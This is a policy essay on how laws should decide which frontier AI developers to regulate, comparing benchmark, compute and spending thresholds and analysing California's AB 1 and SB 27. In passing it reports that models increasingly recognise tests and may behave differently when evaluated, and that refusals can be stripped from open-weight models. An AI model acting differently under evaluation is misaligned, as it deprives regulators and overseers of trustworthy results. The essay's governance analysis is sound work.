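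The four benchmarks can still tell a weak model from a strong one, but they are probably of little use for ranking the leading models of late 2026, because little of the scale is left to separate them. This is a serious problem for the EU, because its law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The agent tests are harder, but scores on one of them, SWE-bench Verified, are also approaching the maximum. A model with 27 billion parameters already gets 77 percent.

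Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this and recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within 1 percentage point of the maximum. That is too late. If those models score 95, 96 and 97 percent, the benchmark would stay in use even though most of the remaining difference may come from chance or from mistakes in the answer key. They would let the regulator lower the maximum to allow for such mistakes, but it would have to do so often.

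The reference model also goes out of date. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic references than GPT-4o. With o1-preview as the reference, two of the 33 models would have reached the threshold instead of nine. The choice of reference model therefore affects the result far more than the statistics do.

### Testing for danger as well as ability

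A model can be very capable without being especially dangerous, and a less capable one may still be good at something harmful. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that adds safety benchmarks to the capability score. These benchmarks measure whether a model produces harmful output or behaves harmfully, such as by deceiving people.

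Every general-purpose model would first take the cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score low on the tests and pass the checks would usually need no more testing. The others, and any model intended for a high-risk field like medical diagnosis regardless of its score, would go on to detailed tests for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

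Vanschoren doesn't settle how the two kinds of result should combine. If a model had to be both highly capable and demonstrably harmful to be in the upper tier, the law would miss the weaker but dangerous models that the proposal is partly meant to find. If either were enough, safety tests could add models to the tier but couldn't keep a highly capable model out, however well it behaved.

The order of testing also creates a gap. A mediocre chatbot with detailed knowledge of pathogens could be excused from further testing after the first round, because the quick checks in that round don't cover weapons. Adding one inexpensive biology test to the first round would help.

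Safety benchmarks are also less mature than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers the benchmarks for cybersecurity fairly advanced, but those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. A survey found 144 safety datasets, many of which cover only one narrow aspect of safety. On AILuminate, which tests responses to 12 kinds of hazard, many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. It is unclear what failure rate should put a model in a stricter legal category.

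Another problem is that these benchmarks often measure what a model will do, which can differ from what it can do. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents will pass, but if its parameters are public, someone can cheaply remove the refusals and get the answers. Regulators should therefore test open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

The Center for Data Innovation's proposed federal definition of a frontier model would focus on capabilities relevant to the harms these laws address, mainly mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The think tank objects that compute thresholds can put two models with identical capabilities under different rules, for example when one is a distilled version of a larger model. A capability definition would treat them alike, but the proposal doesn't name any tests or scores.

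### Problems with tests as legal triggers

Test results come too late for some duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If a law required tight security only after a finished model had done well on a cyberattack test, thieves could have copied its parameters before the requirement took effect.

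Results also depend on how hard the testers try. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues would prescribe the exact procedure, including how many times to run each one. Agent tests are harder to standardise because success depends heavily on the software around the model. For these tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues would require the model to have at least a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. If the regulator used the provider's stated method and got a much better result, the regulator's result would count.

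A provider may want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues think concern for reputation limits this, because a poor result on a well-known benchmark puts customers off. This argument is convincing for MMLU-Pro but much less so for a test of weapons knowledge, since few customers would leave over a low score. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of an even worse incentive, that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings it under stricter rules.

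Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

Mandatory testing by third parties would reduce most of these problems. Bommasani and colleagues see third-party audits as a way to hold companies to the same standard. They add that testing by the American and British government institutes may help show which evaluations are trustworthy. But there may not be enough qualified evaluators yet, and Singer and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

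AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would go further by stationing independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which endorses the bill, says it would also lower the threshold in the state's current law from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

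Under this arrangement, compute determines whose models get tested, and evaluators find out how dangerous those models are. A developer couldn't escape scrutiny by declining to run a test, because evaluators would test any model above the compute threshold. If they had access during training, they could also test unfinished models, which would partly solve the problem of timing. Tests would still go out of date, but the regulator could replace one without changing which companies the law covers.

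### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus less on individual models and regulate the companies that build the most advanced ones. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which US law often regulates according to size. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for drug regulation to focus on the product. They think AI is more like banking, because a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring and faces new kinds of attack after release.

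Some dangers also don't belong to any single model, so a rule that looks at models one at a time could miss them. A spy might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety. Dozens of small models might work together on something that none could do alone. A company could connect a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens to a weaker model that has it.

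If rules apply to the company, regulators also don't have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities, whether they came from a new model or an update, and report sooner if it was about to do something especially risky.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case has become stronger as training compute has become less informative. Caputo (2025) observes that when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could find the large companies behind them by tracking computing resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of what this approach now misses is o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule based on company spending would still have covered OpenAI, which developed the model.

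Spending works well as a threshold in most practical respects. A company knows its budget before training starts, and auditors can check its accounts afterwards. To stay below the threshold, it would have to cut its research, which is a large sacrifice to avoid regulation, or hide some of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among several legal entities, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Such splitting would also be easy to notice because so few firms are involved.

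According to Lawfare, the Trump administration is actively considering another form of company regulation, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers. The organisation would still need a way to decide which companies count as frontier developers.

### Small laboratories and large bystanders

Ordinary measures of company size work badly for AI. Bommasani and colleagues point out that small organisations such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look fairly small by head count. A threshold based on total revenue or staff would also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

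Spending on AI research separates these cases much better. The table applies different thresholds to three invented companies. The supermarket chain has $80 billion in revenue and spends $50 million a year on AI. The new laboratory has no revenue, spends $3 billion on AI research and has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. The small laboratory has little revenue and a modest budget, but it has released a strong model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

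| Threshold | Supermarket chain | New laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over $500 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI research spending over $1 billion | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A model trained with over 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Both of the last two conditions | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

A revenue threshold used alone would cover the supermarket but miss the new laboratory. California's current law applies only to frontier developers, so it does not cover the supermarket, but its stricter duties would still not apply to the new laboratory.

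A threshold based on AI-specific spending could still miss companies like DeepSeek. At $2 an hour for each chip, training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments, but it shows that an influential model can cost far less than $1 billion to train. Like the cost threshold in New York's original bill, a spending threshold will also miss more models as computing gets cheaper, unless legislators lower it.

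Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers. They say they have no very good answer for that case, though they recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the biggest companies would still need their own rules, because the newest dangers would probably appear there first. Such rules are reasonable if the aim is to watch for new dangers, but they do little about a small company that publishes a model with abilities the leaders had a year earlier.

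Someone also has to decide which expenses count. Their sample law covers activities meant to develop models that can reason across many subjects about as well as a person. A chatbot company's main training run clearly qualifies, but its spending on data centres that also serve customers is harder to classify. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven principles for accounting standards that would limit gaming, work consistently across companies and countries, and avoid discouraging safety work. For example, if safety testing counted towards the total, a company with $990 million in other research costs could stay below the threshold by keeping its safety budget under $10 million.

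### California's SB 27

SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, combines a spending threshold with a compute threshold. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the last 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Research spending includes computing and staff pay. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they describe its weaknesses in detail.

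The duties are much heavier than those in California's current law. From 1 April 2027, a covered developer could use only a limited share of its computing power for frontier research. After last changing a frontier model's parameters, it would also have to wait a set period before using the model to automate its own AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the waiting period. A narrow threshold makes sense for restrictions this severe, because covering a company by mistake would do a lot of damage.

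The bill is still at an early stage, as California's legislative session doesn't start in earnest until 4 January 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Congress may also block it. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

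The 10^25 condition can exempt a company that spends more than $1 billion on frontier research, because the bill counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that spent $900 million on those models and $700 million on smaller ones would stay below the threshold, despite spending $1.6 billion in total. A requirement to have trained one such model would exclude almost no company of this size, since a 10^25 FLOP run costs only a few million dollars.

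Lifland and colleagues are even more concerned that the research limits exempt models below 10^25 FLOP. A covered company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately. Because training methods keep improving, the new model could be better at research than older, larger models that had completed the waiting period.

Developers could also choose how to measure their computing power, and those with many kinds of chips would have the most freedom to pick a favourable method. Developers would have to report how they divided their computing power, but independent checks of those reports wouldn't be compulsory until October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect.

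Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. The bill could keep 10^25 FLOP to help decide which companies it covers, then count all of a covered company's general-purpose AI research towards its limit, whatever the size of the models. This would be closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating a company's activities as a whole. But a covered developer could still leave some of the work to start-ups that use its models, because the start-ups' research wouldn't count towards the developer's limit and the results might still reach the developer.
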